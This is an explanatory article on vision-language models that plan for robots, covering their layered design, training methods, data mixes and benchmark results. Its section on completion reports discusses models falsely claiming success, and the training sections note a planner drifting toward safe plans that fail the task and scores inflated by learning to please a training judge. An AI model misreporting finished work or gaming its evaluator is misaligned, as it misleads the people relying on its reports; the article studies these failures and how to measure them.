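# Embodied brain models: vision-language models that plan for robots, and whether their reports of finished tasks can be trusted

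## What an embodied brain model is and where it sits in a robot

An embodied brain model is a vision-language model further trained to plan a robot's task, point to the objects and places involved, and track the task's progress. Another program usually controls the robot's movements. Examples include Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics-ER series, Alibaba's RynnBrain, and RoboBrain from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. Their developers also use the terms "embodied reasoning model" and "embodied foundation model" for roughly the same thing.

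A vision-language model takes in text and images or video, and produces text. A vision encoder turns each image into a series of vectors (lists of numbers) in the same form as the vectors that represent words. A language model then continues the mixed sequence one token, or word fragment, at a time. Given a photograph of a kitchen, the model can list what is on the counter or suggest a recipe. Developers build an embodied brain model from a pretrained vision-language model, called its backbone. RynnBrain's backbone is Qwen3-VL (Dang, Guo and colleagues, *RynnBrain*, 2026).

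### Why a good description is not enough

*Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (Ahn, Brohan et al., 2022) gives the example of someone who has spilled a drink and asks a kitchen robot for help. A language model may suggest using a vacuum cleaner, which is reasonable advice in general but useless if the kitchen doesn't have one or the robot can't operate it.

A model that plans for a robot needs to know more than what the robot can do. In *RoboBrain*, Ji, Tan and colleagues (2025) used a teapot to show what general models lacked. To pour tea, a robot needs the job broken into steps: lift the pot, bring the spout over the cup, tilt. To lift the pot, it needs to know which part it can grip, which roboticists call an affordance, and it needs a path from the gripper's current position to that part. Ji and colleagues attributed these gaps mainly to training data, since few large datasets labelled robot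 work in such detail.

Finding the handle and tracing the path are both examples of grounding, which means linking words to places in the scene, given as points, boxes, paths or 3D positions that a robot can use. General models were poor at this in early 2025. In *Gemini Robotics*, the Gemini Robotics Team (2025) reported that on a test of pointing to parts of objects in photographs, Gemini Robotics-ER hit the right region 71.3% of the time and OpenAI's GPT-4o 16.2%. Newer general models have long since replaced GPT-4o, so this gap is out of date, but it explains why developers began to train separate models for robots.

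An embodied brain model outputs more than text. RynnBrain, for example, also produces points, boxes and trajectories. A head is the part of a model, or the trained output format, that produces one of these kinds of output. The next section explains how developers train heads.

Unlike a photo caption, a plan can also go out of date while the robot is carrying it out, because someone moves the cup or the gripper slips. The model therefore has to take in new images as the robot works and revise the plan to fit them.

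### Three layers

Most robot systems of this kind divide work by speed. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (Grid Robotics, 2026) describes this division most fully and names three layers.

| Layer | What it does | Typical components | Time per decision or update |
|---|---|---|---|
| System 2 (S2) | Interprets the request, chooses the next step, checks the result | An embodied brain model or a general frontier model, plus its harness | About a second to tens of seconds |
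| System 1 (S1) | Carries out single steps such as a grasp; finds objects; plans motions | Action policies, object detectors, motion planners | About 5 to 200 milliseconds for control skills |
| System 0 (S0) | Keeps the body stable and drives the joints to their targets | Balance and tracking controllers | About 1 to 20 milliseconds |

The harness in the first row is the software around a model. A model by itself only turns one input into one output. The harness selects which camera images go into that input, keeps a record of earlier steps, supplies the model's tools, and carries out its decisions by turning the output into a call to a skill.

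The work is divided this way because the layers run at different speeds. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* cites a measurement in which one call to GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's frontier model, took 18.56 seconds when the model issued a robot's actions directly. A person's grip begins to tighten about 74 milliseconds after an object starts to slip. A planner that takes seconds cannot catch a slipping cup, so the lower layers keep running while S2 computes its next decision. A separate event monitor checks for events that need an immediate response, such as a person stepping into the robot's path, and can stop the body without waiting for S2.

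The layers are roles, and one model can fill several of them. *ACE-Brain-0.5* (ACE-Brain Team, 2026) presents a single model with 8 billion parameters that plans, locates objects, generates navigation and manipulation actions, and estimates its own progress. A model sold as a "brain" may also fill only half of the S2 role. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* counts a component as S2 only if it both decides how to proceed and judges whether the last step worked. The ACE-Brain Team's table of rival systems lists planning but not monitoring for both RynnBrain and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6. However, Google DeepMind (2026) lists success detection among Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6's specialities, so this competitor's table is weak evidence.

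### Following one request

*Envisioning Agentic Robotics* works through a hypothetical example to show how the layers should interact. In it, someone tells the robot, "Find the red cup and bring it to the dining table."

S2 splits the request into four subtasks: locate the cup, grasp it, carry it and place it. It first calls a perception module in S1 with a description of the cup. The module returns a location, which the harness stores with the time of the observation. S2 then calls a grasp skill, which converts camera images into targets for the arm, and S0 converts the targets into joint movements. S0 sends back joint positions, contact and pose, and the skill sends back its status and the latest images. S2 uses this evidence to judge whether the gripper holds the cup securely enough to carry. During the carry, the lower layers keep control while S2 receives new images. After the placement,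 S2 checks that the table is supporting the cup and that the cup is in the requested place.

The harness has to distinguish past events from present states, because it remains true that the robot grasped the cup even if the robot is no longer holding it a second later.

While the robot is reaching, the person changes their mind and wants the blue cup instead. The event monitor interrupts S2, which sends the grasp skill a stop request. The arm may still be moving after that, so the harness must confirm that it has stopped before sending a conflicting command. S2 then views the scene again and starts over with the blue cup. The grasp skill reports success, but the wrist camera shows the cup still on the shelf. The gripper followed the skill's commands exactly but missed the cup. S2 attributes the miss to a grasp point hidden by the cup's handle, so it views the cup from another side and tries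 a different grasp.

Without the camera check, S2 would have sent an empty gripper to the dining table, and every later step would have relied on a false assumption.

### Brain, action policy and frontier model

An action policy is a learned program that turns camera images and an instruction into robot movements. The usual kind is the vision-language-action model, or VLA. A VLA is easy to confuse with an embodied brain model because both may be built on the same kind of backbone, but a VLA outputs motor commands, while an embodied brain model outputs plans, points and judgements of progress.

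*Gemini Robotics 1.5* (Gemini Robotics Team, 2025) illustrates the pairing with a request to pack a suitcase for London. The embodied brain model, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, checks the travel itinerary and the weather forecast, then gives instructions such as "pack the rain jacket into the luggage". The VLA breaks each instruction into movements that last a few seconds each.

The team also measured how much the choice of planner matters by running the same VLA with two different planners on eight long tasks with real robots. One planner was Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, an embodied brain model, and the other was Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general model without the extra robot training. With the general model, 44.5% of subtasks failed, compared with 22% with the embodied brain model. Most of the difference came from wrong plans or instructions, which fell from 25.5% to 9%. Errors about when a subtask had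 ended fell only from 6% to 4%. Failures of the VLA itself also fell, from 13% to 9%, perhaps because it received clearer instructions or perhaps by chance. The result supports specialised training over a general model of 2025, but it does not settle the comparison with the frontier models of late 2026.

The other alternative is a general frontier model, with no robot training for the job, placed in a harness that connects it to a robot. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, removed the action policy. GPT-6 Astra chose each target position for the gripper, and software with no learned components calculated the joint movements. On RoboDojo, a simulated benchmark of 42 manipulation tasks, Astra completed 22.48% of attempts, more than any of the 40 trained policies on the public leaderboard. The older GPT-5.5, with the same software, completed 0.88%. Astra did badly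 on tasks that required precision.

*Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026) includes a hybrid set-up in which an action policy named π0.5 proposed each movement and Astra could keep or correct it. The robot followed π0.5 in 85.6% of control steps, and Astra generated or corrected the rest. Astra's role in this set-up is close to that of an embodied brain model, though it lacks the specialised training.

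### From SayCan to the releases of 2026

The first planners in this line, such as the language model in SayCan (Ahn et al., 2022), received only text. The robot had a fixed list of skills, each with a short description. For each skill, the language model estimated how likely the description was to be a useful next step, and a second learned function used the current camera image to estimate how likely the skill was to succeed. SayCan multiplied the two numbers, ran the skill with the highest product, added its description to the text and repeated the process until the highest-scoring entry was the word "done".

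Across 101 instructions in a mock kitchen, SayCan chose a correct plan 84% of the time and carried it out 74% of the time. In a real office kitchen, it still planned correctly 81% of the time, but execution fell to 60%. On the longest tasks, most failures came from stopping too early, for example after fetching one of two objects. The planner also might get no signal that a skill had failed, so it could output "done" before the task was finished.

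*Inner Monologue* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2022) added the result of each skill to the planner's text. The results came from a success detector, a separate model or program that judges from recordings or sensor data whether an attempt succeeded. In 120 kitchen trials, some with people deliberately spoiling the robot's actions, SayCan alone completed 30.8%. Adding the success detector raised this to 48.7%, and adding human-supplied descriptions of the objects present raised it to 60.4%. Huang and colleagues also recorded that the robot repeats finished work when the detector misses a success, and that the planner continues as if a skill had succeeded when the detector wrongly reports success.

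Driess, Xia and colleagues (2023) built PaLM-E, a language model that takes images and robot sensor readings as direct input, and trained it on robot tasks. It still produced only text. Other policies carried out its instructions, and the model then planned again from new observations. PaLM-E fits the definition of an embodied brain model, though the name came later.

The specialised models became a recognisable family in 2025. RoboBrain appeared in February. In March Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics-ER alongside a separate VLA, and that autumn version 1.5 controlled the whole task, including the decision to move on to the next step. RynnBrain followed in February 2026, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 in April, ACE-Brain-0.5 in July and Gemini Robotics ER 2 at the end of July. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes ER 2 as coordinating with the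 VLA and tracking progress until the task is finished. By September researchers were testing GPT-6 Astra in the same role and, in trials such as RoboDojo's, without any action policy beneath it.

In *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, Hansen and Xu (2026) say that knowing when a task is done is one of the hardest challenges in robotics. Their model placed video frames in the correct one of five progress bands 57.4% of the time, more often than the other models they compared.

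### When the robot reports "done"

*Envisioning Agentic Robotics* separates four questions about any command: whether the system accepted it, whether execution has ended, whether the intended physical effect occurred, and whether that effect is what the person wanted. A grasp skill that returns "success" for the cup may answer only the first two. The third depends on where the cup is now, and the fourth on whether it is the right cup on the right table.

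A completion report is the model's own statement, at the end of a task, that it has succeeded or failed. A report of success should mean that all four answers are yes, but the model infers the last two from whatever images and messages the harness supplies. If the model reports success when the task is not complete, it has made a false success claim. If the attempt reaches a time or step limit before the model reports success or failure, the result is a missing report, even if the cup is standing on the table.

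Measuring these errors requires a hidden verifier and an interactive task. The verifier has access to the true state of the world and never reveals its verdict to the model. In a simulator, for example, the program can look up where the cup is. In an interactive task, the system carries out the model's decisions, and the model receives the results before deciding again. A static test, which asks questions about fixed images or video, can show whether a model recognises a finished task in someone else's recording, but not whether it will stop at the right moment in its own work.

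A high success rate also doesn't show that the reports are reliable. In the RoboDojo trials, Astra could move the gripper or give up, but it could not declare success. The simulator alone decided the outcome. The 22.48% therefore measures how often Astra completed its tasks, and the trials produced no completion reports to check.

Plain accuracy can also mislead. If a robot succeeds in nine attempts out of ten, a judge that approves every attempt is right 90% of the time but catches no failures. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the share of successes judged correctly and the share of failures judged correctly, is 0.50, the same as guessing.

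A person in the next room who hears "done" can be certain only that the model has reported success. Whether to check that the cup is on the table depends on how often that system has wrongly reported success on that kind of task.

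## How a vision-language model is turned into an embodied brain

Embodied brain models begin as general vision-language models. Developers choose a backbone, decide on a format for the points and plans it will write, gather examples in that format and train the model on them. Some also add reinforcement learning, and some then connect the model to an action policy or convert it into one. Alibaba's RynnBrain is the main example here because its developers openly released two generations, along with their data sources and training settings. *RynnBrain 1.1* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026) presented the second generation at the end of July.

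### Choosing a backbone

Most of these models start from Alibaba's Qwen family, whose weights anyone can download. RynnBrain 1.0 and ACE-Brain-0.5 are built on Qwen3-VL, and RynnBrain 1.1 is built on the newer Qwen3.5. These backbones can already recognise objects, read labels and follow instructions. A model could hardly learn all that from scratch on robot data, because good training data is scarce, which Dang and colleagues consider a fundamental bottleneck for the field. RynnBrain leaves the backbone's structure unchanged.

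A small model answers faster and runs on cheaper hardware, but a large one usually gives better answers. RynnBrain 1.1 comes with 2, 9 or 122 billion parameters. The largest version is a mixture of experts, a network that sends each token through only some of its parts, so it uses about 10 billion parameters for each token.

Size helps some abilities more than others. On RefSpatial-Bench, where the model must find a spot from a description of its surroundings, scores rose with size from 58.5 to 67.2 to 79.1. On a test of predicting paths, they stayed between 68.8 and 70.0. Li and colleagues argue that training data matters more than size for pointing, because even the largest Qwen3.5 averages below the smallest RynnBrain 1.1 on the six pointing and path tests they list. But four of those tests are Alibaba's own. On the two outside tests, the largest Qwen3.5 scored 69.3 and 59.8, against 58.5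 and 59.6 for the smallest RynnBrain. The smallest RynnBrain still did well for a model one-sixtieth the size, but not as well as the averages suggest.

The rival families have changed too. RoboBrain had reached version 2.5 by the July 2026 comparisons. NVIDIA's Cosmos family now includes Cosmos 3, which is broader than Cosmos-Reason2, a model that answers in text. *RxBrain* (2026), a report from Tencent, describes Cosmos 3 as a single framework for understanding, generation, simulation and action.

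### What "adding a head" means

Most developers train a vision-language model for planning and grounding without adding separate output layers, although the phrase "adding planning and grounding heads" suggests otherwise. In many older networks, a head is a few extra layers at the end that turn the network's internal vectors into an output such as the four numbers of a box. RynnBrain instead writes coordinates as whole numbers, one token after another, with the same decoder that writes its sentences. NVIDIA's *Vesta* (2026) describes the same arrangement for an 8-billion-parameter planner, and the model card of DeepCybo's *PhysBrain 1.5* specifies "no task-specific heads". In these models, a "grounding head" is the trained ability to write two numbers when asked for a point.

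The samples below are invented and involve a robot facing a red cup on a shelf. The first five follow RynnBrain 1.1's formats. The last follows *EmbodiedBrain* (2025), which presents a planner from the Chinese company ZTE.

| Output | Sample | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Point | (478, 655) | The cup's handle, measured from the left and from the top |
| Box | (380, 580), (490, 740) | Two opposite corners of a rectangle around the cup |
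| Path | (810, 300), (690, 420), (560, 560), (478, 655) | Waypoints that bring the gripper to the handle |
| Contact point | (478, 655), 30 | The centre of the grasp, and the angle of the line between the gripper's fingers |
| 3D position | centre (0.12, −0.05, 0.83), size (0.09, 0.09, 0.10), rotation (0, 0.40, 0) | A box in space, in metres and radians relative to the camera |
| Subtask list | [Navigate, Shelf], [Pick, Cup], [Navigate, Table], [Place, Cup, Table] | Steps that a program can match to the robot's skills |

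Image coordinates run from 0 to 1,000 whatever the size of the image. On an image 1,280 pixels wide and 720 high, the point (478, 655) is 612 pixels from the left and 472 from the top. One unit is 1.3 pixels wide and 0.7 high, so rounding to whole numbers moves a point by less than a pixel.

For the 3D box, the model also needs the camera's intrinsics, such as the focal length, which describe how the lens maps the scene onto the image. RynnBrain 1.1 writes the box's nine values as whole numbers too, and software converts them back to metres and radians. Only the 2B and 9B models have this training.

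The contact point replaced the format used in RynnBrain 1.0, which described a grasp by the four corners of a tilted rectangle. Li and colleagues dropped the rectangle because a cup allows many good grasps, and because the rectangle's size depends on the gripper and on the habits of whoever labelled the data. A model could propose a good grasp and still score badly because it did not match the reference rectangle. The new format leaves out depth, the direction of approach and how far to open the gripper, so the action policy must supply them. Li and colleagues found no standard way to score contact points and show only examples, so no measurements yet support the change.

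The models differ more in how they write plans than in how they write points. EmbodiedBrain writes a spoken reply, then a plan in words with each step marked as navigation or manipulation, then the action list. RynnBrain includes locations in the plan, so a step about lifting a cup also gives the position of the cup or its handle. Vesta writes short notes on its observations, the task's progress and the reason for the next step, then writes only the next subtask. Its harness stores these outputs and includes a selection of past subtasks and camera frames in the next request.

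Writing everything as tokens lets a model use a location in the middle of its reasoning. Dang and colleagues report that a RynnBrain 1.0 variant that alternates sentences with points gained about 7% on complex tasks such as predicting paths. Using tokens also lets developers keep their existing software for training and running language models, an advantage that DeepCybo stresses. PhysBrain 1.5 takes the approach furthest by adding new tokens for robot movements and for pictures of the near future.

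The drawback is that nothing in the network separates the output formats. *ACE-Brain-0.5* warns that a model trained on everything at once may keep its knowledge of a task and still answer in the wrong format. If a robot's software needs two numbers, for example, it can do little with a correct description of the handle.

### Plans that include pictures

For some outputs, developers add new components to the model. The instruction "Put the cup on the table" doesn't specify where on the table the cup should go or which way up, so Tencent's RxBrain generates an image after each written step, showing the scene once that step is done.

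RxBrain is a mixture of transformers, a network that processes different kinds of token in separate pathways, which exchange information through shared attention. Of its 6.2 billion parameters, about 1.5 billion handle text, another 1.5 billion handle incoming images, and 2.4 billion only generate pictures. The component Tencent calls a head has 7 million parameters. A separate, frozen network converts pictures to and from a compressed form.

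The model makes pictures by flow matching. During training, the developers blend a clean compressed image x₀ with random noise ε in proportions set by t, a number between 0 and 1:

xₜ = (1 − t)x₀ + tε

The model learns to predict ε − x₀, the direction from the image towards the noise. To generate an image, it starts from pure noise and moves against the predicted direction in small steps. RxBrain then passes the image through its vision encoder, as if a camera had taken it, and writes the next step of the plan.

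The training video must show a visible result for each action. Tencent started with 50,177 hours of video of robots, simulations and people at work. A multimodal language model cut the footage into steps, chose a start and an end frame for each step, and described it. A checking stage then corrected some inaccurate descriptions and rejected steps with no clear visible change, keeping 21.5 million of about 28.6 million candidates. The examples range from the change within one step to the final state of a whole task.

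With GPT-5.5 as judge, *RxBrain* reports a score of 0.78 out of 1 for the steps the model planned in words, but 0.52 for the correctness of the goals it imagined as pictures. The overall score fell from 0.69 for two-step plans to 0.55 for eight-step plans, because the model uses each imagined picture as evidence for the next step. If it imagines a cup on the wrong shelf, every later step is affected. RxBrain also points less accurately than RoboBrain 2.5, a smaller model in that comparison. Imagined pictures may still help an action policy that needs a visual goal, but on these results they are no substitute for looking at the real scene.

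Developers disagree about how much to put in one network. *RynnUnify* (2026), from Alibaba, takes a similar approach to RxBrain, with a 16-billion-parameter model that plans in alternating text and video and has an extension for robot control. *GigaBrain-0.7* (Ye, Sun and colleagues, 2026) instead coordinates three systems: one for understanding and planning, one for prediction and evaluation, and one for action and control.

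### Training data

RynnBrain 1.0 learned from 19.89 million examples. Grouping the published counts by purpose gives an unexpected picture of a model meant to plan.

| Purpose | Examples (millions) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| General images and video | 4.80 | 24.1% |
| Understanding objects, space, written text and first-person video | 7.67 | 38.6% |
| Locating objects, areas, grips and paths | 7.26 | 36.5% |
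| Planning manipulation | 0.16 | 0.8% |

Planning makes up less than 1% of RynnBrain's training examples. Its developers seem to rely on the backbone for much of the knowledge of what to do, and to focus their own training on where to do it. NVIDIA says it deliberately weighted Vesta's training mix towards spatial skills. Spatial intelligence, navigation and grounding make up about 70% of the mix, and data from real robots makes up 4.3%. A fifth of EmbodiedBrain's supervised data is for planning, but that set has only about 253,500 examples, so RynnBrain still has roughly three times as many planning examples.

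People label little of this training data by hand. For first-person video, Dang and colleagues used one model to list the objects in view, a second to draw boxes around them, and a third to track them from frame to frame. The first model then generated questions and answers about each object, and people filtered the results. This produced 712,000 examples.

RynnBrain 1.1's 2.6 million grasp examples come mostly from simulation, where working grasps are already known. Li and colleagues rendered an image of each object and projected the grasp onto it. They discarded views in which the object was too small, cut off or hidden, or the grasp was out of sight. Without that filter, some examples would have trained the model to name a contact point that the image did not show.

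For 3D boxes, the team combined about a million images covering some 12,000 categories with 1.85 million synthetic images of only 928 objects. The first set is varied, but its boxes come from software that estimates depth from a single view, sometimes incorrectly. The synthetic images have exact boxes.

Some of EmbodiedBrain's planning examples come from ALFRED, a collection of simulated household tasks. ZTE's pipeline converts each expert demonstration into a list of steps, takes six pictures around the room at 60-degree intervals, and records a bounding box for each visible object. The next step is to go to the target if it is visible, or to search for it if not. Once the robot picks an object up, the pipeline deletes the object's box because the object is no longer there. This gives the model some practice at treating locations as temporary, which matters when someone moves a cup.

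*EmbodiedBrain* also tested five data mixes and found that adding more planning data did not improve planning. With the same general and spatial data, the model averaged 61.69 on planning tests after training on 45,500 planning examples and 61.05 after training on 70,000. More general and spatial data raised the spatial average from 69.18 to 70.87 but lowered the planning average from 62.31 to 60.87. Adding 20,000 questions about first-person video, which asked what someone had just done or should do next, raised the planning average to 64.64 and lowered the spatial average by 0.6 points. Each mix appears to have had one training run, so differences of a point or less may be noise, but the gain from the video questions is larger.

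### Supervised training

In supervised training, developers give the model an image or video, a request and the correct answer, and adjust its parameters to make that answer more probable. RynnBrain's loss, the quantity that training reduces, is

L = −Σᵢ log P(yᵢ | y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁, V)

Here V is the visual input, and y₁, y₂ and so on are the tokens of the answer, whether words or coordinates. Suppose the right answer is the point (478, 655). If the model gives 478 a probability of 0.5, that token adds 0.69 to the loss, compared with 0.11 at a probability of 0.9.

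This formula treats a coordinate as a choice among 1,001 options and gives no credit for a near miss, so an answer of 479 counts as wrong in the same way as 12. The model evidently learns from millions of examples which numbers lie close together, though the formula does not require it to.

RynnBrain 1.0 averages the loss within each example before averaging across examples. Dang and colleagues chose this to avoid a slow exchange of token counts between processors. It also affects what the model learns, because a 500-token description counts as much as a ten-token point. If every token counted equally, the description would count fifty times as much.

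ACE-Brain-0.5 gave more weight to the clash of formats and trained the tasks separately. It made four specialised versions of the model: one for spatial questions and planning, one for locating objects, one for navigation and one for estimating progress. Subtracting the original Qwen3-VL parameters θ from each version's parameters θᵢ gives a "task vector", τᵢ = θᵢ − θ, which records what the specialised training changed. An optimisation procedure then searched for a single set of parameters whose layers respond as much as possible like those of all four specialists and the earlier ACE-Brain-0. Finally, the merged model was fine-tuned briefly on a small mix of all the tasks.

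*ACE-Brain-0.5* reports that the merged model regained its performance after only a few updates. Its developers conclude that merging had disturbed its output formats but not its abilities. That is plausible, but the paper's main results do not compare this procedure with simply mixing the data, so the benefit of the extra stages is unknown. Sharing one model across tasks may reduce performance on some of them. On one simulated navigation test, the shared model reached the goal in 57.4% of attempts, compared with 62.2% for a version specialised for navigation. On a second test, both scored just under 64%.

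### Reinforcement learning

Supervised training gives the model one right answer per example, but most household tasks have several workable plans. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own plans, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. EmbodiedBrain uses a version of group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that researchers at DeepSeek introduced in 2024 to train language models in mathematics.

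In GRPO the model writes a group of G answers to the same request, and a reward function gives each answer a score rᵢ. The method then works out how far each score lies above or below the group's average:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Aᵢ is the answer's advantage. Four plans with rewards of 0.2, 0.2, 0.7 and 0.9 have advantages of −0.97, −0.97, 0.65 and 1.30. Training then adjusts the model to increase

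J = average over all answers i and tokens t of min(ρᵢₜAᵢ, clip(ρᵢₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Aᵢ)

The ratio ρᵢₜ is the token's probability under the updated model divided by its probability when the model wrote the answer. Training raises the probability of tokens in good plans and lowers it for tokens in bad ones. The clip function keeps the ratio between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, where ε is often around 0.2. Clipping removes the incentive for large changes in one update. Many versions also subtract a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model.

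With long plans, all four attempts may fail and receive the same reward, in which case every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them. ZTE's variant of this method, Step-GRPO, makes the problem easier by including the first few steps of a reference plan in the request. For example, the reference plan for "Rinse a mug and place it in the coffee machine," a task from ZTE's tests, might have nine steps. If the request includes the first five, the model only has to write the last four, and some of its attempts are likely to succeed.

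In GRPO's notation, the request q becomes q together with the steps s₁, …, sₖ, and k varies at random from example to example:

ρᵢₜ = P_new(oᵢₜ | q, s₁, …, sₖ, earlier tokens) / P_old(oᵢₜ | q, s₁, …, sₖ, earlier tokens)

Here oᵢₜ is token t of answer i. The rest of the method stays the same. When the model is in use, it receives no such hints and must write the whole plan.

For planning tasks, the reward has two parts, each between 0 and 1. One comes from rules that check the format, including whether every action is on the permitted list. The other comes from a language model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, which judges how well the plan agrees with a reference answer. ZTE's team found that with the rules alone, the model being trained tended towards safe plans that did not complete the task. Giving the rules more weight also made training less stable.

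When selecting practice questions, the team tested whether each one depended on its picture. They hid between 0 and 90% of the pixels, tried each level ten times, and recorded the level at which the model's accuracy fell below 10%. A model that still answers correctly with most of the picture hidden is probably relying on the wording, and would learn little about seeing from that question.

*EmbodiedBrain* reports that Step-GRPO outperformed ordinary GRPO and DAPO, a related method, in its own scenarios. The paper's tables allow a rough estimate of what the whole reinforcement stage added. On four spatial tests, Qwen2.5-VL with 7 billion parameters averaged 53.38, the best supervised mix 70.27 and the finished 7B model 71.40. On EgoPlan-Bench, a planning test based on first-person video, the scores were 41.30, 46.05 and 49.10. If the comparison of mixes used the 7B model, as its scores suggest,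 supervised training produced nearly all of the spatial gain and about three-fifths of the planning gain, and reinforcement the rest.

ZTE's internal planning test probably measures, in part, how well a model has learned to write plans that its training judge, Qwen3-30B-A3B, scores highly. The same judge appears to have written the test's reference plans. The 7B model scored 85.8 on this test, compared with 30.0 for its backbone, but when a simulator carried out the plans, the 7B model completed 31 of 99 tasks and its backbone completed 23. The 32B model completed 46 tasks and its backbone 25.

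*ME-Brain-1.0* (2026), from the carmaker Li Auto, uses reinforcement learning at a different point, before two expert models are combined. Its developers trained one expert for robot tasks and another for general agent work, such as using tools. Each had supervised training and then reinforcement learning. The developers then combined the two through distillation, in which one model learns to reproduce the behaviour of others.

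### Whether robot training costs general ability

Fine-tuning can erase abilities the backbone had. Developers usually guard against this by including general images and video in the training mix, which seems to have worked for EmbodiedBrain. The 7B model stayed within about 1.5 points of its backbone on tests of general reasoning, diagrams and university-level questions, and its score for following instructions about images rose from 39.56 to 43.61. On the same instruction test, the *EmbodiedBrain* paper reports a score of 30.82 for RoboBrain 2.0, which started from the same backbone. That figure comes from a competitor, but it suggests that the loss depends on how developers train the model, not just on the use of robot data.

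The 122B RynnBrain 1.1 model got worse at something closer to its purpose, answering questions about robot scenes. It scored 54.3 on ERQA, a test of such questions, while the Qwen3.5 model it was trained from scored 62.0. The 2B and 9B models both scored higher than the models they were trained from. Training on a fixed set of robot examples may harm a strong general model more than a weak one, though a single test cannot establish that.

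Some of RynnBrain's largest gains over its backbone also look doubtful. On MMSI-Bench, which asks four-option questions about sets of images, Li and colleagues record 9.2% for the 122B Qwen3.5, far below the 25% expected from guessing. *RxBrain* records 31% for the 4B Qwen3.5. If the scoring program rejected answers because of their format, that would explain a below-chance score better than poor spatial reasoning would. Li and colleagues cite this group of tests to argue that larger general models get worse at such reasoning without robot training, but that argument needs a more reliable measurement.

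Specialising a model can also weaken related skills. ACE-Brain-0 could answer questions about road traffic. ACE-Brain-0.5, which added work on grounding, navigation and manipulation, scored between 3 and 14 points lower on all six driving tests. Xiaomi instead trained MiMo-Embodied on driving and indoor robot tasks together. *ACE-Brain-0.5* reports that the 7B MiMo-Embodied did better than ACE-Brain-0.5 on four of the six driving tests but worse on most of the spatial ones. A model tends to keep a skill when its training data still includes examples of it, but each skill it keeps leaves less room for others.

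### From plans to movement

The simplest way to connect a planner to an action policy is to have the planner send it messages. Vesta sends its next subtask to GR00T N1.6, a policy from NVIDIA. Vesta also keeps count when someone asks for a certain number of pieces of fruit in a bowl, because GR00T alone has no memory of how many it has already moved. Developers can replace either model without retraining the other, but the robot has to run both, and the message is all the policy receives from the planner.

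ACE-Brain-0.5 attaches a policy to the planner's network. An added module, the action expert, uses flow matching to turn the language model's internal state into short sequences of movements. A small, fast vision encoder gives the action expert fresh images between the language model's slower updates. For this set-up, the developers froze the backbone and trained only the new parts, so learning to move could not damage the model's planning and pointing abilities.

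RynnBrain-VLA turns the backbone itself into the policy. Its input is an instruction, several camera images, the robot's joint positions and a block of random numbers. The network refines the random numbers into the next 32 steps of movement, again by flow matching. After every five steps, it starts computing a new set, using the remaining steps of the old one as a guide so that the arm does not jerk from one plan to the next.

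One policy can learn from several robots because they share a list of 81 numbers covering arms, grippers, hands, torso and head. Each robot uses only part of the list. A two-armed robot with simple grippers uses 23 numbers, and one with two many-jointed hands uses 54. Training ignores the numbers a given robot doesn't use.

The conversion also tests whether the earlier robot training helped. Li and colleagues trained one policy from RynnBrain and another from a general Qwen model, using the same demonstrations and settings. Over three tasks with 20 attempts each, the RynnBrain policy succeeded 52 times and the Qwen policy 36, a gap too large to attribute to chance. A further version trained on several tasks and robots together succeeded 55 times, too close to 52 to count as an improvement. The main gap can be attributed only to RynnBrain's training as a whole, because no policy in the comparison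 started from a version of RynnBrain trained without 3D boxes or contact points.

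## What tests of seeing, pointing and planning on fixed images show

When developers say that an embodied brain model is the best of its kind, they usually mean that it scores highest on static tests, which use stored images or video. The table gives an invented item for each main kind of static test.

| Kind | Sample item | Scoring | Tests of this kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial questions | After a video of a kitchen: "How far is the cup from the sink, in metres?" | Share of correct choices, or partial credit for a number near the true one | VSI-Bench, MMSI-Bench, MindCube |
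| Pointing | "Point to the free space on the shelf, left of the red cup." | Share of points that land inside the labelled region | RefSpatial-Bench, PointArena |
| Affordances | "Where should the gripper hold this mug?" | The same, with the handle as the region | RoboAfford |
| Plan choice | A video stops once someone has filled a kettle: "Which of these four actions comes next?" | Share of correct choices | EgoPlan-Bench2 |
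| Progress questions | Frames of a gripper closing beside a cup: "What went wrong?" | Share of correct answers | ERIQ |

Progress questions come closest to the judgement behind a completion report. *Unified Embodied VLM Reasoning with Robotic Action via Autoregressive Discretized Pre-training* (2025) introduces the ERIQ test and reports that its own model classified 93.1% of mistakes correctly and gave the right recovery 85.7% of the time. These scores are far above Gemini Robotics ER 2's score for placing frames in progress bands, but the two tests measure different skills, and naming a mistake is easier when the question implies that there was one.

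### What the developers report

The largest RynnBrain 1.1 model scored highest on VSI-Bench, MMSI-Bench and RefSpatial-Bench of all the models Li and colleagues compared. The table adds three tests on which the results are more mixed or the rival models' scores look odd.

| Test | RynnBrain 1.1 122B | Qwen3.5 122B (backbone) | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench (space in video) | 75.0 | 66.6 | 48.8 | 49.2 |
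| MMSI-Bench (several images) | 52.0 | 9.2 | 49.2 | 37.5 |
| MindCube (scenes from few views) | 89.6 | 30.8 | 70.8 | 10.4 |
| RefSpatial-Bench (pointing) | 79.1 | 69.3 | 65.5 | 26.7 |
| ERQA (questions on robot scenes) | 54.3 | 62.0 | 70.5 | 47.5 |
| RynnBrain-Trajectory (paths) | 69.7 | 62.8 | 72.0 | 72.8 |

Gemini 3 Pro beat RynnBrain by 16 points on ERQA, and both frontier models predicted paths slightly better than RynnBrain on Alibaba's own test. Both frontier models came out before GPT-6 Astra.

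The nearest reference for ACE-Brain-0.5 is its predecessor, ACE-Brain-0, because the main comparison table has no column for the newer model's backbone. ACE-Brain-0.5 beat its predecessor on 14 of 18 spatial and grounding tests, with the largest gain on RefSpatial-Bench, from 26.0 to 55.6. *ACE-Brain-0.5* reports that the model also scored higher than GPT-5.4 on that test (55.6 against 15.7) and on VSI-Bench (62.2 against 52.6). It scored lower than the older Gemini 2.5 Pro on MMSI-Bench (35.5 against 38.0) and ERQA (46.3 against 55.7).

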